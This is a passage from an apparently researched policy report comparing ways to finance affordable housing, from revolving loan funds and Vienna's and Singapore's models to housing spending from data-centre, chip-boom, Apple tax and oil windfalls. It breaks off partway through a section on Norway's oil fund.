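The largest American programme for building low-rent homes, the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit, works less directly, by reducing the federal taxes of investors who put money into buildings whose rents are limited, usually for 30 years. Carlson (2026), in *The Social Housing Development Authority*, cites research that the middlemen who pool the investors' money take between 10% and 27% of what the credits could raise. Most projects also need three or four other sources of finance, and some in California and New York need more than ten, each with its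 own checks and deadlines.

Federal capital grants are simpler but small. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Increase Dedicated Resources for the National Housing Trust Fund*, the fund receives 0.042% of the business of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and must spend at least three-quarters of its money on homes for the poorest renters. It had allocated about $3 billion since 2016, enough for roughly 9,000 grants of $334,000.

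### Montgomery County's revolving loans

A revolving loan fund lends money to construct a building, gets it back after tenants move in, and lends it again for the next one. Montgomery County, Maryland, a wealthy suburb of Washington, started the best-known American example in 2021. According to county councillor Friedson's *Presentation on Montgomery County's Housing Production Fund*, it replaces financing in which a bank typically lends 65% of the cost of an apartment building at 8% and private investors supply the rest, wanting a return of 15–20% a year.

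On a $100 million building, the investors' $35 million costs between $5.25 million and $7 million a year. A county loan of the same amount at 5% costs $1.75 million a year. After five years the owners repay the county, mainly with an ordinary long-term mortgage. The county's housing agency becomes the majority owner, so a later private owner cannot let the rent limits lapse.

At least 30% of the flats have income limits. Most of these are for households earning up to half of the area median income (the income of the middle household in the region). That limit isn't very low near Washington. *Local Affordable Housing Production and Preservation Programs Across the Washington Metropolitan Region* (Carrizosa and Yetvin, 2026) puts it at $83,050 for a family of four, which implies a rent of up to about $2,080 a month. The other tenants pay market rent, which helps to cover the lower rents.

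The first building, the Laureate, has 268 flats and opened in 2023. The fund lent $14.3 million of its $121 million cost after the developers had trouble finding finance, and Friedson reported that it was 98% let. Two more projects bring the total to 1,144 homes, 454 of them below market rent, according to Remapping Debate's *Revolving loan funds* (2026). As of April 2026 the Laureate's loan had not yet been repaid, and the Housing Opportunities Commission of Montgomery County's *Housing Production Fund* lists several thousand planned homes that depend on loan repayments. Moran's *County-backed loan fund unlocks thousands of affordable housing units* credits the county with more than 3,000 affordable homes, but that figure covers the entire pipeline, including market-rent flats.

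Friedson expects the fund to finance 6,000 homes in twenty years for $54 million of taxpayers' money, or $30,000 for each of the 1,800 with income limits. That is far less than a $334,000 grant, mostly because the homes are for different people. Cheap construction loans do almost nothing for someone who can pay only $750 a month.

Other places have had mixed results. Massachusetts's fund had $50 million when developers asked it for $400 million, and it has so far committed money to 262 homes. Utah put $300 million into its fund but lent only $13.8 million, for 154 homes. Its legislature required the money to go through banks and capped the interest rate, which left the banks little reason to take part.

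Nobody has good data on how many of these loans will fail. Remapping Debate cites losses of 10–20% at similar funds that lend to small businesses. If a $100 million fund used its interest to pay its bondholders and lost 10% of its loans every five years, it would have about $66 million left after twenty years.

These funds also don't need a large yearly income. The Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank that promotes them, estimates that a single federal payment of $2 billion, matched by other money, could support 30,000 more homes a year. Even forty times that payment would be a one-time $80 billion, so a government with hundreds of billions to spend every year would have to use most of it on something else, such as grants that make homes affordable to poorer people.

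### A national public developer

Carlson's proposed authority would combine the two methods. This federal agency would buy land and run-down buildings, build or renovate homes, and then transfer them to local governments, tenants' cooperatives or non-profit groups. Congress would give it $30 billion a year for grants, and the Treasury would lend it additional money. Forty percent of its homes would go to households earning up to 30% of the area median income, 30% to those earning up to 50%, and 30% to tenants paying market rent.

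Carlson estimates that the authority would create 1.39 million "new social housing units" in ten years. The estimate comes from the earlier work with Baiocchi and colleagues, who assumed that half of the homes would be existing ones, bought for about $94,000 each and renovated for $120,000. The authority would therefore add only about 700,000 homes to the country's supply, or 70,000 a year. The purchase price is the median for distressed buildings in 2022, and it would probably rise if a federal agency bought tens of thousands of these homes a year.

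Rents may also be lower than budgeted. Baiocchi and colleagues promise that nobody will pay more than 25% of their income, but their building budgets assume 30%. For the tenant on $30,000, the 25% cap lowers the rent from $750 to $625 a month, which barely covers the running costs, so grants would have to cover nearly the whole cost of the flat.

Carlson expects public development to cost 25% less than a typical tax-credit project because it avoids developers' fees and expensive construction loans, but acknowledges in a footnote that some of the 25% is tax-credit accounting, not real cost. Private lenders charge a lot for construction loans because some projects fail, so part of the saving on loans would come from the Treasury bearing that risk instead. The stronger argument for the agency is that borrowing from one lender could remove the need for ten sets of lawyers.

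### Vienna's payroll contribution

Vienna has subsidised housing for about a century. The city counts 220,000 municipal flats and 200,000 cooperative flats built with its subsidies, and about half of its residents live in them. Employers and employees each pay 0.75% of wages toward housing, according to the city's social housing website. Euronews (2024) put the city's yearly spending on housing at more than €400 million, or about €200 per resident. At that rate, the United States would spend about €68 billion a year.

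The city lends this money on good terms to limited-profit housing associations, which charge rents based on what their buildings cost and put surpluses into more housing. Their rents are typically 25% below the market, according to the European Investment Bank. Since 2018, Vienna has also required most of the housing on large newly rezoned sites to be subsidised, with a cap on what the builder pays for the land. The cap stops landowners from collecting the subsidy through higher prices.

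Rent in the municipal flats is €6.67 per square metre, against €12–22 in private ones, SBS reports. For a 60-square-metre flat, that is about €400 a month instead of €720 to €1,320. The Climate and Community Institute's *Green Social Housing* (2025) attributes the city's low rents to widespread rent control as well as subsidised housing. Rents are also low because much of the public stock is old and its builders paid off the debt long ago.

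Carlson notes that about three-quarters of Viennese earn little enough to qualify. This gives the system many voters who want to keep it, but it also lets well-paid tenants hold flats that poorer people are waiting for. About 800,000 people across Austria were on the associations' waiting lists, according to Housing Europe's *The State of Housing in Europe* (2025), although some already had an association flat and wanted a different one. Romano's *Restoring the affordability and improving the functioning of the housing market* recommends lower income limits, regular checks on tenants' incomes and higher rents for those who no longer qualify.

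A payroll contribution is an awkward way to pay for homes from the gains of automation. If machines reduced total wages by a fifth, the contribution would raise a fifth less, just as more people needed help with their rent.

### Singapore's state-built flats

Singapore's government builds homes to sell. Nearly four in five residents live in flats from its Housing and Development Board, and most of them own a 99-year lease. In 2025 a family could buy a new flat if it earned up to S$14,000 a month, well above the median household income. The Board charges less than similar flats sell for on the open market, and first-time buyers on lower incomes get grants of up to S$120,000.

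Most buyers pay their mortgage out of compulsory savings. Younger employees and their employers together put 37% of wages, up to a ceiling, into accounts that the worker can use for housing, health care and retirement. The Board loses money on the flats, and the government covered a loss of about S$6.8 billion in the year to March 2024, or more than S$1,100 per resident. Part of that loss is money the Board paid the government for land.

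Singapore's housing model is hard to copy because of land. A 1966 law gave the government wide powers to buy land compulsorily, and for years after 1973 it could pay owners a past price instead of the current one. The government now owns about 90% of the island. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for land it takes, which courts interpret as the market price.

Singapore has been better at giving people access to homes than at keeping prices down. Owners of public flats can resell them after five years at whatever buyers will pay. This gives ordinary families a share of rising land values, but the next family has to pay the higher price. Resale prices rose by about half between 2020 and 2025, after the pandemic delayed thousands of new flats.

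### What $350 billion a year would build

The AI fund that the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders describes would pay out about $350 billion a year. At $300,000 a home, that is enough for about 1.2 million homes. Most of the actual examples cost more, and the number of homes falls accordingly:

| Cost of a home | Basis | Homes a year | Years to build 7.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Round figure | 1,170,000 | 6.3 |
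| $364,000 | Baiocchi and colleagues' average | 960,000 | 7.6 |
| $451,000 | The Laureate | 775,000 | 9.4 |
| $560,000 | The Syracuse example | 625,000 | 11.7 |

The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *NLIHC Releases The Gap 2026* (2026) gives the latest estimate of the shortage of rental homes for the poorest American renters as 7.2 million. Campaigners often describe an earlier figure, 7.3 million, as the American housing shortage. The estimate measures how many more rental homes would have to be affordable to the poorest renters, and not occupied by better-off tenants, for each of those renters to have one. There are only 35 such homes for every 100 of these households. Rent subsidies could close some of the gap without any construction by making existing flats affordable.

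Estimates of how many homes the country physically lacks range from 1.2 million to 8.2 million, according to the Economic Security Project. If the shortage is 3.7 million, as Freddie Mac estimates, and each home costs $300,000, the money would close the gap in a little over three years.

That assumes the country could build so fast. American builders completed about 1.6 million homes in 2024, the most since 2006. Another 1.2 million would bring the total to 2.8 million a year, well above the record of about 2.4 million homes started in 1972. Carlson's plan would need up to 160,000 building workers for 139,000 homes a year, half of them renovations. At the same ratio, 1.2 million new homes would need more than 1.3 million workers, about a sixth of the current American construction workforce.

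The government could attract those workers by paying more, but that would raise the cost of every other building too. If costs rose by 20%, the $350 billion would pay for about 970,000 homes instead of 1.2 million. A programme that started small and grew over several years would give builders time to train people and order materials. It would also suit a tax on productivity gains, which raises little at first.

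The homes would also need upkeep. If tenants paid no rent, running 7.3 million homes would cost $53 billion to $64 billion a year, based on Baiocchi and colleagues' figures. If that money came out of the same $350 billion, construction would take about 6.7 years instead of 6.3, and upkeep would continue to take 15–18% of the fund's payout indefinitely.

American public housing has deteriorated for lack of that money. The Economic Security Project reports that Congress cut public housing funding by 17% after inflation between 2000 and 2019, and that cities have demolished more than 250,000 public homes since the 1990s. Carlson cites a repair backlog of $169 billion for the roughly 900,000 that remain. That is about $190,000 a home, or half the price of a new one. Private homes wear out too, and the country loses about 350,000 homes of all kinds to disrepair each year.

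A government with limited money might do better to keep old, cheap homes standing. According to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies, the number of American rentals under $1,000 a month has fallen by seven million in ten years, because landlords raised the rent or the homes disappeared.

### How many private homes public building displaces

Public building can also reduce private building. A family that moves into a public flat no longer rents a private one, so a private developer may decide not to build. Public and private projects also compete for land and workers.

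In a 2005 study, the economists Todd Sinai and Joel Waldfogel compared American towns with more and less subsidised housing. They estimated that for every three subsidised homes, the private market provided two fewer homes than it otherwise would have. At that rate, 1.2 million public homes a year would add only about 400,000 to the total. Displacement was smaller in larger housing markets, and in places where the programmes reached fewer of the people who qualified.

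In 2010, Michael Eriksen and Stuart Rosenthal found a worse result for the tax-credit programme: reduced private construction of rental homes offset nearly all of the new subsidised ones. But Michael Murray found that in the United States from 1935 to 1987, public housing for the poorest people added to the total number of homes, while subsidised housing for people on moderate incomes mostly displaced private homes.

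Subsidized homes for the poorest tenants displace the least private building, probably because those tenants would otherwise have doubled up with relatives or had no home at all, so no developer was planning to build for them. Tenants with moderate incomes would often have rented a new private flat, or one left empty by someone who moved into a new flat. But homes for the poorest tenants also need the largest grants. A government that spreads its money over cheaper, mixed-income projects can announce more homes, but more of them would have been built anyway.

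Friedson argues that Montgomery County's fund adds homes without displacing private investment. That is plausible for the Laureate, whose developers had already struggled to find the money. It is less certain for later projects, because a developer who can get a 5% loan has little reason to look for investors who want 15%.

Public building can also add more homes in a slump than in a boom. When private builders stop because rents are flat, public projects can hire workers and buy sites that nobody else is using. In a boom, the same projects would mostly bid them away from private builders. Remapping Debate reports that the number of American apartments under construction in December 2025 was more than 30% below its 2023 peak. A public developer that wanted to add the most homes would keep building through slumps, which requires steady money when tax revenue usually falls.

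Displacement matters less if the aim is to house particular people. Even if every public flat replaced a private one, tenants earning $30,000 would have homes they could not otherwise have afforded, though building the flats would be an expensive way to do what a rent subsidy does.

### Why builders have not become more productive

If each worker could build more homes, public and private builders would compete less for workers. But *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023), by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, found that output per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Output per hour in American business as a whole more than doubled over that time.

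To check whether bad price data explained the fall in productivity, they counted houses and square feet per worker, and found stagnation or decline there too. They also found that building work moved slightly toward less productive states, whereas in most industries the more productive firms and places win business from the others. The Federation of American Scientists gives a milder figure for single-family homes, a 12% productivity gain between 1987 and 2016, but that is still tiny for three decades.

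Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues argue in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2024) that local land-use rules keep projects small, which keeps building firms small and gives them little reason to invest in better methods. If a builder spends $1 million on a design and the machines for it, that adds $2,000 to the cost of each house in a development of 500, but $200,000 to each in a development of five. The number of homes built per worker rose strongly from 1940 to 1970, when developers put up whole suburbs at a time, and fell afterwards as these rules became stricter.

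One estimate is that American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if their firm sizes matched those in manufacturing. It relies on a guess that half of the link between size and productivity is causal. Construction productivity has also been weak in many other rich countries, which have different planning laws, so land-use rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation for America's weak productivity.

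Building homes in factories avoids bad weather and lets workers repeat the same task. Manufactured homes, which American factories build on a steel frame and deliver by road, cost 25–65% less than equivalent houses built on site, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But many towns restrict them, and federal law has long required them to keep the frame permanently, which makes them hard to stack.

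Factory-built flats have a more uneven record. One San Francisco developer used factory-made modules for a building of 145 small flats for people who had been homeless. The project was about 30% faster and 25% cheaper than similar ones, according to the Terner Center, a housing research group at the University of California, Berkeley. But Katerra, which raised about $2 billion to build homes in factories, went bankrupt in 2021. A factory has to pay for its buildings and staff even when orders fall, as they do in housing slumps.

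A public developer could give factories steady orders, as the 1966 Commission wanted, although the government's first attempt, Operation Breakthrough, had disappointing results. In a smaller, more successful example from Carlson, New York's public housing agency asked manufacturers for a heat pump that would fit in a window and got two models that workers can install in under two hours. The heat pumps cut energy use by 87%.

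By 2026, construction robots and 3D printers were doing useful work but had not made the typical American home noticeably cheaper. Near Austin, the company ICON printed the concrete walls of 100 houses for the homebuilder Lennar. Crews still built the foundations and roofs conventionally, and the houses sold for about $450,000 to $600,000. Other robots mark out floor plans or finish plasterboard. Framing accounts for only about a sixth of the cost of building an American house, so automating it could save at most that much. Larger savings would require machines to take over many more of the jobs on a site.

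AI has made more difference to the paperwork. Haggerty and colleagues describe software that finds vacant lots in aerial photographs and estimates how a change in parking rules would affect construction. They also report that in a two-year project with Cornell Tech, leading models could not reliably interpret zoning codes, which have many exceptions and inconsistent formats. That result is already dated, because current models read long legal documents far better. But better reading would not have solved Atlanta's problem, which was that sales between public agencies were not recorded in the tax records.

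Faster permits help most where official review is the main cause of delay. Software can check a plan against the building code overnight, but it cannot shorten a public hearing or provide a water supply.

If builders became 60% more productive and wages were 40% of the cost of a home, the wage bill per home would fall by 37.5% and the home would be 15% cheaper. The $350 billion would then pay for about 1.4 million homes a year instead of 1.2 million. The effect on the labour shortage would be larger, because building 1.2 million homes would take about 840,000 workers instead of 1.3 million.

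## Windfalls already directed to housing: Virginia, South Korea, Ireland and Kuwait

Four governments have spent part of a windfall on housing or said they would. Henrico County in Virginia taxes data centres, South Korea taxes chipmakers, Ireland collected back taxes from Apple, and Kuwait sells oil. Only the first two windfalls are related to AI. Ireland and Kuwait are useful comparisons because both had plenty of money and still ran short of homes.

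### Henrico County's housing trust

Henrico, a county of about 340,000 people beside Richmond, has 37 data centres. In May 2024 it set up a $60 million housing trust funded by the property taxes they pay. According to Henrico County's *Affordable Housing Trust Fund*, commercial and non-profit builders apply for money and county fee waivers, and in return sell new homes to first-time buyers at a lower price. A non-profit group, the Partnership for Housing Affordability, runs the trust for the county.

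If the trust contributes $80,000 toward a townhouse that a builder would otherwise sell for $380,000, the buyer pays $300,000 and saves about $500 a month on a 30-year mortgage at 6.5%. Actual prices have ranged from $185,000 for a two-bedroom flat to $350,000 for a four-bedroom house, according to WKAR's *From Virginia to Lansing*.

Buyers must earn between 60% and 120% of the area median income, which Richmond Magazine puts at roughly $61,320 to $122,640 for a family of three. The trust allocated $9.8 million in its first 17 months, and by September 2025 it had helped finance 119 homes. That is about $82,000 a home, excluding fee waivers, although the two figures may not cover the same homes. The county's target of 750 homes in five years implies a similar subsidy of $80,000 each.

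An $80,000 grant helps these buyers a lot because they can nearly afford a home already. A tenant who earns $30,000 would need a grant of about $334,000 toward a new flat, and the trust does not help that tenant. The trust also reaches few people. Axios' *Henrico's five-year plan to tackle affordable housing and homelessness* reports that more than 38,000 households in the county, about 30% of the total, have at least one housing problem. The 750 homes would help about 2% of that number.

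By the summer of 2026 the trust had approved 472 homes and buyers had completed 85 purchases, according to Henrico Citizen's *As Va. officials weigh data center pushback*. That was 11% of the target, with nearly half of the five years gone. Eric Leabough, the county's director of community revitalisation, said many of the homes had yet to be built, which left the county "at the mercy of construction timelines". The approvals make the target reachable, but purchases would have to rise from about 40 a year to about 240 for the rest of the period.

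Whether the discount lasts beyond the first buyer depends on who owns the land. If the buyer of the $300,000 townhouse can resell it at the market price, that buyer keeps the $80,000 and the next family pays full price, as happens with resold public flats in Singapore. A land trust prevents this by keeping the plot, selling only the building and limiting the resale price. Senator Mark Warner has called Henrico's scheme a "combination land bank and housing trust fund". But a land bank holds plots until somebody builds on them, so his description leaves unclear who owns the land after a sale.

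### Depending on data centres

The trust's money comes from data centres, and many residents want fewer of them. Henrico has limited new data centres since it created the trust, and Richmond Magazine expects this to affect later funding, which depends on a review in 2029. Shelby Carney of the Partnership for Housing Affordability told WKAR that money was still coming in, because the county already had so many data centres and had been able to raise the tax rate on them. Companies can't easily move a building full of servers, so the tax should keep raising money for some years. But they replace the servers regularly and could put the next ones in another county.

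Loudoun County, also in Virginia, has far more data centre revenue and has used much of it differently. Henrico Citizen reports that the county expects $1.3 billion from data centres in 2027 and has cut its property tax rate every year for a decade while also spending on schools. The tax cuts help homeowners more than prospective buyers, because buyers bid up the price of a house with a lower tax bill. Despite the revenue, county supervisors scheduled a vote for September 2026 on pausing new data centre applications.

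Virginia also gives up revenue to attract data centres. Its sales tax exemption saves the companies an estimated $1.6 billion a year, more than 26 times the size of the Henrico trust. Some of them, but not all, would have come without the exemption, so the county's tax revenue overstates the public's gain by an unknown amount.

In Lansing, Michigan, city councillor Peter Spadafore has proposed setting aside 10% of the revenue that the city-owned utility, the Board of Water and Light, receives from data centres. The money would pay for new homes and for help for homeless people and tenants at risk of losing their homes. The local head of Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, supported the idea, but one resident called it a way to manipulate support for a proposed downtown data centre. Spadafore described the plan as a work in progress and said the percentage could change.

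Taking a share of revenue could be a mistake, because the utility has to buy or generate the electricity it sells. If a data centre pays $10 million a year and costs $8.5 million to serve, a 10% share takes $1 million of the remaining $1.5 million. If it costs $9.5 million to serve, only $500,000 remains, and other customers have to cover the other $500,000 of the share. Taking a share of the surplus instead would avoid this.

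### South Korea's dividend proposal

South Korea's windfall is about 2,500 times the size of Henrico's trust. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make most of the advanced memory chips that AI data centres need. The Next Web's *South Korea plans a ‘future response fund’* (2026) reports projections that their combined operating profits would exceed 600 trillion won this year, up from about 90 trillion the year before. South Korea taxes large companies' profits at about a quarter, so the increase alone could bring in around 125 trillion won ($94 billion) in tax, before tax breaks.

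On 11 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, President Lee Jae Myung's chief of staff for policy, wrote on Facebook that the whole nation had spent half a century building the industrial base behind these profits. Kim argued that part of the gains should therefore be "structurally returned to all citizens", according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026), and cited Norway, which saves its oil revenue in a state fund. The Taipei Times reported that Kim proposed spending the money on young people's start-ups, a basic income for farming and fishing communities, help for artists and better pensions. Kim's list did not include housing, and few of the uses are the equal payments to everybody that the word "dividend" suggests.

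The stock market fell by more than 5% in a single day, according to AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing*. The presidential office said within hours that the post was Kim's personal opinion, and Samsung and SK Hynix shares then recovered some of their losses. This suggests that the proposal contributed to the fall, but there were other possible causes. The main index had just come close to a record 8,000 after a month of rapid gains, and Samsung's workers were threatening to strike over bonuses.

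Investors may also have misunderstood the plan. Financial News described Kim's idea as sharing out tax revenue the boom was already producing, but the Taipei Times described it as a tax on AI profits. Only a new tax would have reduced what shareholders receive. Kim's references to companies' "excess profits" made it easy to read the plan as a new tax. Park Su-young of the opposition People Power Party called the plan socialist-style distribution and asked where chipmakers would find money to invest when the boom ended.

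### The Future Response Fund

In July the government revived the idea without the dividend. Connor (2026) reported in *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom* that the president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, had announced a "Future Response Fund", or Future Fund. It would invest in chips, robots and data centres, and help people in their 20s and 30s with housing, start-ups and jobs.

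In August the budget ministry explained which tax revenue would go into the fund. It separates "windfall" revenue, which is above the long-term trend, from "excess" revenue, which is above the official forecast (The Korea Times, *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom*, 2026). Suppose the trend for a year is 300 trillion won, the ministry forecasts 450 trillion, and the tax offices collect 480 trillion. The windfall is 150 trillion and goes into the fund. The excess is 30 trillion, which the government can put into the fund, spend through an extra budget or use to repay debt.

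The ministry draws the trend through the last ten years of tax revenue, according to 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안]총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*. This is simple to check and needs no judgement about which profits come from AI. But several boom years in a row would pull the trend upward, so less of the same revenue would count as a windfall. The rule also covers only money going into the fund and reserves no share of it for housing.

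The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, after the two main parties made a last-minute deal to create the fund. The People Power Party had wanted to use the money to repay government debt. It secured two changes, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The government may alter the fund's spending by up to 20% without parliament's approval, instead of the 30% it asked for, and the fund may use surplus money to redeem government bonds. According to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026), the fund is expected to start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won (about $152 billion), made up of 162.3 trillion from the original plan and 39.2 trillion of excess revenue.

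### Rent grants from a chip boom

The clearest housing item in the fund is a monthly rent grant for young people. The government's September plan gave the grant 231.9 billion won, about 0.5% of the 45.4 trillion won the fund would spend in 2027 (임 and 이, 2026, *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다*). The Assembly raised the grant's budget to 269.4 billion won, about twice this year's figure.

Young tenants in South Korea can receive up to 200,000 won a month, about $150, if they live apart from their parents and own no home. 비즈N's *월소득 274만원 이하 청년에 월세 최대 20만원 지원* (2026) reports that the income limit will rise from 1.54 million won a month to 2.74 million. The real change is smaller because officials used to ignore 30% of an applicant's earnings, so people earning up to 2.2 million won already qualified. The budget would cover about 112,000 people, around 1% of South Koreans aged 19 to 34, if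 each received the full amount for twelve months. A one-room flat in Seoul rents for roughly 700,000 won a month, so the grant covers less than a third of it.

The grant adds no homes. If a public flat costs 300 million won to build, the same budget would pay for about 900. The grant helps over 100 times as many people next year, but the flats would still be there in 2070. Landlords might also capture part of the grant by raising rents, particularly in Seoul, where builders have little land.

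South Korea's building programme is far bigger than the rent grant, and most of it does not depend on the new fund. The land ministry planned to spend about 30 trillion won of its 2027 budget on public housing, according to 이데일리's *국토부, 주택공급 30조 투입…청년 주거사다리 강화 효과는[2027 예산안]* (2026), which also reports doubts about whether the plans will produce homes that people can move into. The government is aiming for 1.19 million public homes by 2030. *공적주택 53% 무주택 청년·신혼·고령자에 공급…금융·주거비 지원 확대* (변, 2026) reported that 625,000 of them would go to young people, newlyweds and older people who own no home. On 2 December the government also announced that public bodies would buy existing homes and let them cheaply for up to 20 years, which changes who can afford those homes but does not increase their number.

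Critics say the fund pays for the wrong things. The parliament's budget office found that nearly half of the 45.4 trillion won would go to programmes that recur every year, such as child allowances, according to The Korea Herald's *[Editorial] Future fund's misuse* (2026). The newspaper called the fund a piggy bank for today. President Lee answered that the fund would raise growth and keep public finances stable as tax revenue swings, as Yi (2026) reported in *Lee pitches future-oriented fund…*.

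The criticism applies to the rent grant too. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) warns that the windfalls may disappear from 2029. A tenant who signs a lease in 2028 relying on the grant could then lose it, unless the fund saves enough while the windfalls last to keep paying.

In early December Kim Min-seok, a former prime minister, was still promoting a national dividend out of excess tax revenue, despite worries that it would push up prices. If the fund paid out all 201.5 trillion won at once, each of about 52 million residents would get 3.9 million won, or $2,900. If it paid out 5% each year, each resident would get about 194,000 won a year, slightly less than a tenant can receive from the rent grant in one month.

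### Ireland's €14 billion from Apple

Ireland's windfall of about €14 billion, roughly €2,600 for each resident, came from a court case over Apple's taxes. In 2016 the European Commission decided that Ireland had given Apple illegal state aid through two tax rulings. The rulings let an Apple subsidiary assign most of its European profits to a "head office" that had no staff and paid no tax anywhere. The Commission calculated that the subsidiary paid 0.005% tax on those profits in 2014. Ireland fought the decision alongside Apple because it wanted to stay attractive to multinational companies, and lost in the EU's highest court in September 2024.

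No law directed any of Apple's tax to housing. The government said it would spend the money on infrastructure, including housing, water, electricity and transport. When it revised its national investment plan in July 2025, it set aside about €10 billion of additional funding for the water company, the electricity networks and a Dublin metro line. Housing received a large budget through ordinary spending. Once the money is in the same budget, nobody can trace how much of it built homes, and the amount may be very small. The €1.25 billion that the government promised its public developer, the Land Development Agency, in October 2024 came from selling shares in a bank that the state had rescued.

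At about €400,000 for a new house, Ireland's €14 billion windfall would pay for 35,000 homes. That is roughly one year's construction, as Ireland's statistics office counted 30,330 completed homes in 2024 and about 36,000 in 2025. It is also far fewer than the country needs. A state commission estimated in 2024 that Ireland had been short of between 212,500 and 256,000 homes in 2022, and the government wants 300,000 new homes by the end of 2030, an average of about 50,000 a year.

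Building capacity seems to have limited Irish housing more than money did. Ireland already had a budget surplus without Apple's tax. But new homes need water and sewers, and the water company, Uisce Éireann, said in 2025 that it had the funding to connect about 35,000 homes a year. Dublin also needs another sewage works. The project won planning permission in 2019, lost it in court in 2020 and won it again only in 2025. More money would not have helped much in the meantime, although the legislature could have changed the planning law.

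Spending windfall money on water pipes may therefore produce more homes than building homes directly. Suppose a €200 million sewage works allows private builders to put up 20,000 homes that would otherwise be impossible. The works would cost €10,000 per home, compared with €400,000 to build one. The calculation holds only if builders want to build there and nothing else stops them.

Money did matter for some projects. In 2025 the housing ministry withdrew its support for nearly 500 social homes on several Dublin sites after the estimated cost, including decades of maintenance, reached about €1 million per home. Many private apartment schemes had planning permission but would have cost more to build than buyers could pay. Ireland completed 7,871 new social homes in 2024, against a target of 9,300. The Apple money could have saved some of these schemes, at a high price per home, but Ireland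 would still have needed more pipes, permits and workers to build 50,000 homes a year.

### Kuwait's oil and the right to a house

Kuwait has used oil revenue for housing since the 1950s, and its terms are the most generous of the four. Kuwaiti families of any income can apply to the state for a home, usually when the couple marries. The state usually offers a plot of 400 square metres and an interest-free loan of 70,000 dinars, about $228,000, to build on it. It also subsidises building materials by up to 30,000 dinars. A family receives 150 dinars a month toward its rent while it waits.

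An interest-free loan on these terms is mostly a subsidy. A family that repays 100 dinars a month, the minimum, takes 58 years to pay back 70,000. At an interest rate of 4%, those repayments are worth about 27,000 dinars today, so the other 43,000 is a subsidy. With the materials, the public cost is up to 73,000 dinars, or about $237,000, not counting land, roads and cables. Henrico spends about a third of that on each buyer.

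About 100,000 families were on Kuwait's housing waiting list in 2025, and many had been there for more than ten years. If the state hands out 8,000 plots a year, a family joining a list of that length would wait more than twelve years. If 8,000 newly married couples also apply each year, the list would not get shorter.

The queue is long partly because the benefit is so valuable. A private plot in an established part of Kuwait City can cost several hundred thousand dinars, so even wealthy couples have reason to apply. An income limit would shorten the list, as would offering smaller plots or flats, but many Kuwaitis regard a detached house as a right of citizenship. Foreigners, who make up more than two-thirds of the population, don't qualify and rent privately.

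The Kuwaiti state owns more than nine-tenths of the country's land, but oil operations occupy some of it and the rest is mostly desert without roads, water or power. At Al-Mutlaa, a new town north-west of the capital with about 28,000 plots, families received plots on paper years before they could start building. Kuwait had the money and the land throughout, but building had to wait because contractors had not yet laid the pipes.

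The cost is also becoming a problem. Loans and materials for all 100,000 families would cost up to 10 billion dinars, about 40% of a yearly state budget of some 24.5 billion. The rent allowance paid to families while they wait costs up to 180 million dinars a year and adds no houses. Oil provides roughly nine-tenths of the government's income, so a fall in its price leaves the state with less money to house the same families.

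### The four compared

| | Henrico County | South Korea | Ireland | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Property tax on data centres | Taxes above the ten-year trend, mainly from chipmakers | Back taxes from Apple | State-owned oil |
| Rule that sends it to housing | The county reserved the whole trust for first-time buyers | None; each budget decides | None; the government chose infrastructure | Citizen families have a legal claim to a home |
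| Amount | $60 million | $152 billion in the fund, about $200 million a year for rent grants | About €14 billion, with no set share for homes | No ceiling; up to about $325,000 in loans and materials per family |
| Homes | 85 bought by summer 2026, target 750 | None from the fund yet; rent grants for about 112,000 people | None that anyone can trace to the money | Many tens of thousands since the 1950s; about 100,000 families waiting |
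| Main obstacle | Construction time, and opposition to data centres | The chip cycle, and spending that recurs | Water, permits and workers | Roads and utilities, and an offer that everyone wants |

The governments made different promises, which left different risks with the people who need homes. Henrico fixed the amount of money, so if building costs rise by a quarter, the $60 million pays for about 600 homes instead of 750. Kuwait promised the home itself, so families wait longer when costs rise or oil prices fall. South Korea fixed only how money enters its fund, and Ireland fixed nothing, so in both countries housing competes with every other use each year. Earmarking, or reserving revenue by law for a named purpose, got Henrico's money to housing, but the sum was small and the county had not yet promised it to anyone else.

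South Korea's windfall is the closest of the four to a gain from AI, but it comes from selling equipment for AI, and automation may not have caused any of it. If AI companies stopped buying chips for two years, the windfall would vanish, even though firms already using AI would still be saving labour.

Henrico's revenue is less directly tied to AI profits. The county taxes buildings and machines, and many data centres store photographs or run ordinary websites. The revenue is steadier than a share of AI profits, since a data centre owes property tax even in a bad year, but it won't grow in step with what AI earns.

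Ireland and Kuwait are only analogies, because neither has an AI windfall. Ireland's Apple case resembles the problem of taxing foreign AI companies, because the profits came from intellectual property that a company could assign to almost any office. Ireland needed eight years and a court ruling to collect the tax, and a government that counted on AI licence fees to pay builders could face a similar delay. Kuwait is a closer match for a future in which machines do nearly all the work, because its government gets its revenue mainly from an asset and hardly taxes wages. However, Kuwait owns its oil, so it never had to decide how much of the gain it could tax.

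## Who controls the money and how much may be spent each year

A government with $7 trillion in AI shares could spend it all within a few years or spend only the returns indefinitely. A payout rule limits how much of a fund the government may spend each year, but it works only if later politicians keep to it. Norway and Alaska both put oil revenue into funds, and each has long debated its payouts.

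### Norway's 3%

Norway puts all of the state's net income from oil and gas into a fund that invests abroad. At the end of 2025 the fund was worth about 21,500 billion kroner, or roughly $370,000 for each resident, according to Blöchliger and Jin of the OECD. The government withdraws enough to cover the gap between its spending and its non-oil income. Under a rule in place since 2001, withdrawals should, over time, equal the fund's expected return after inflation. The government puts this return at 3%, down from 4% before 2018.

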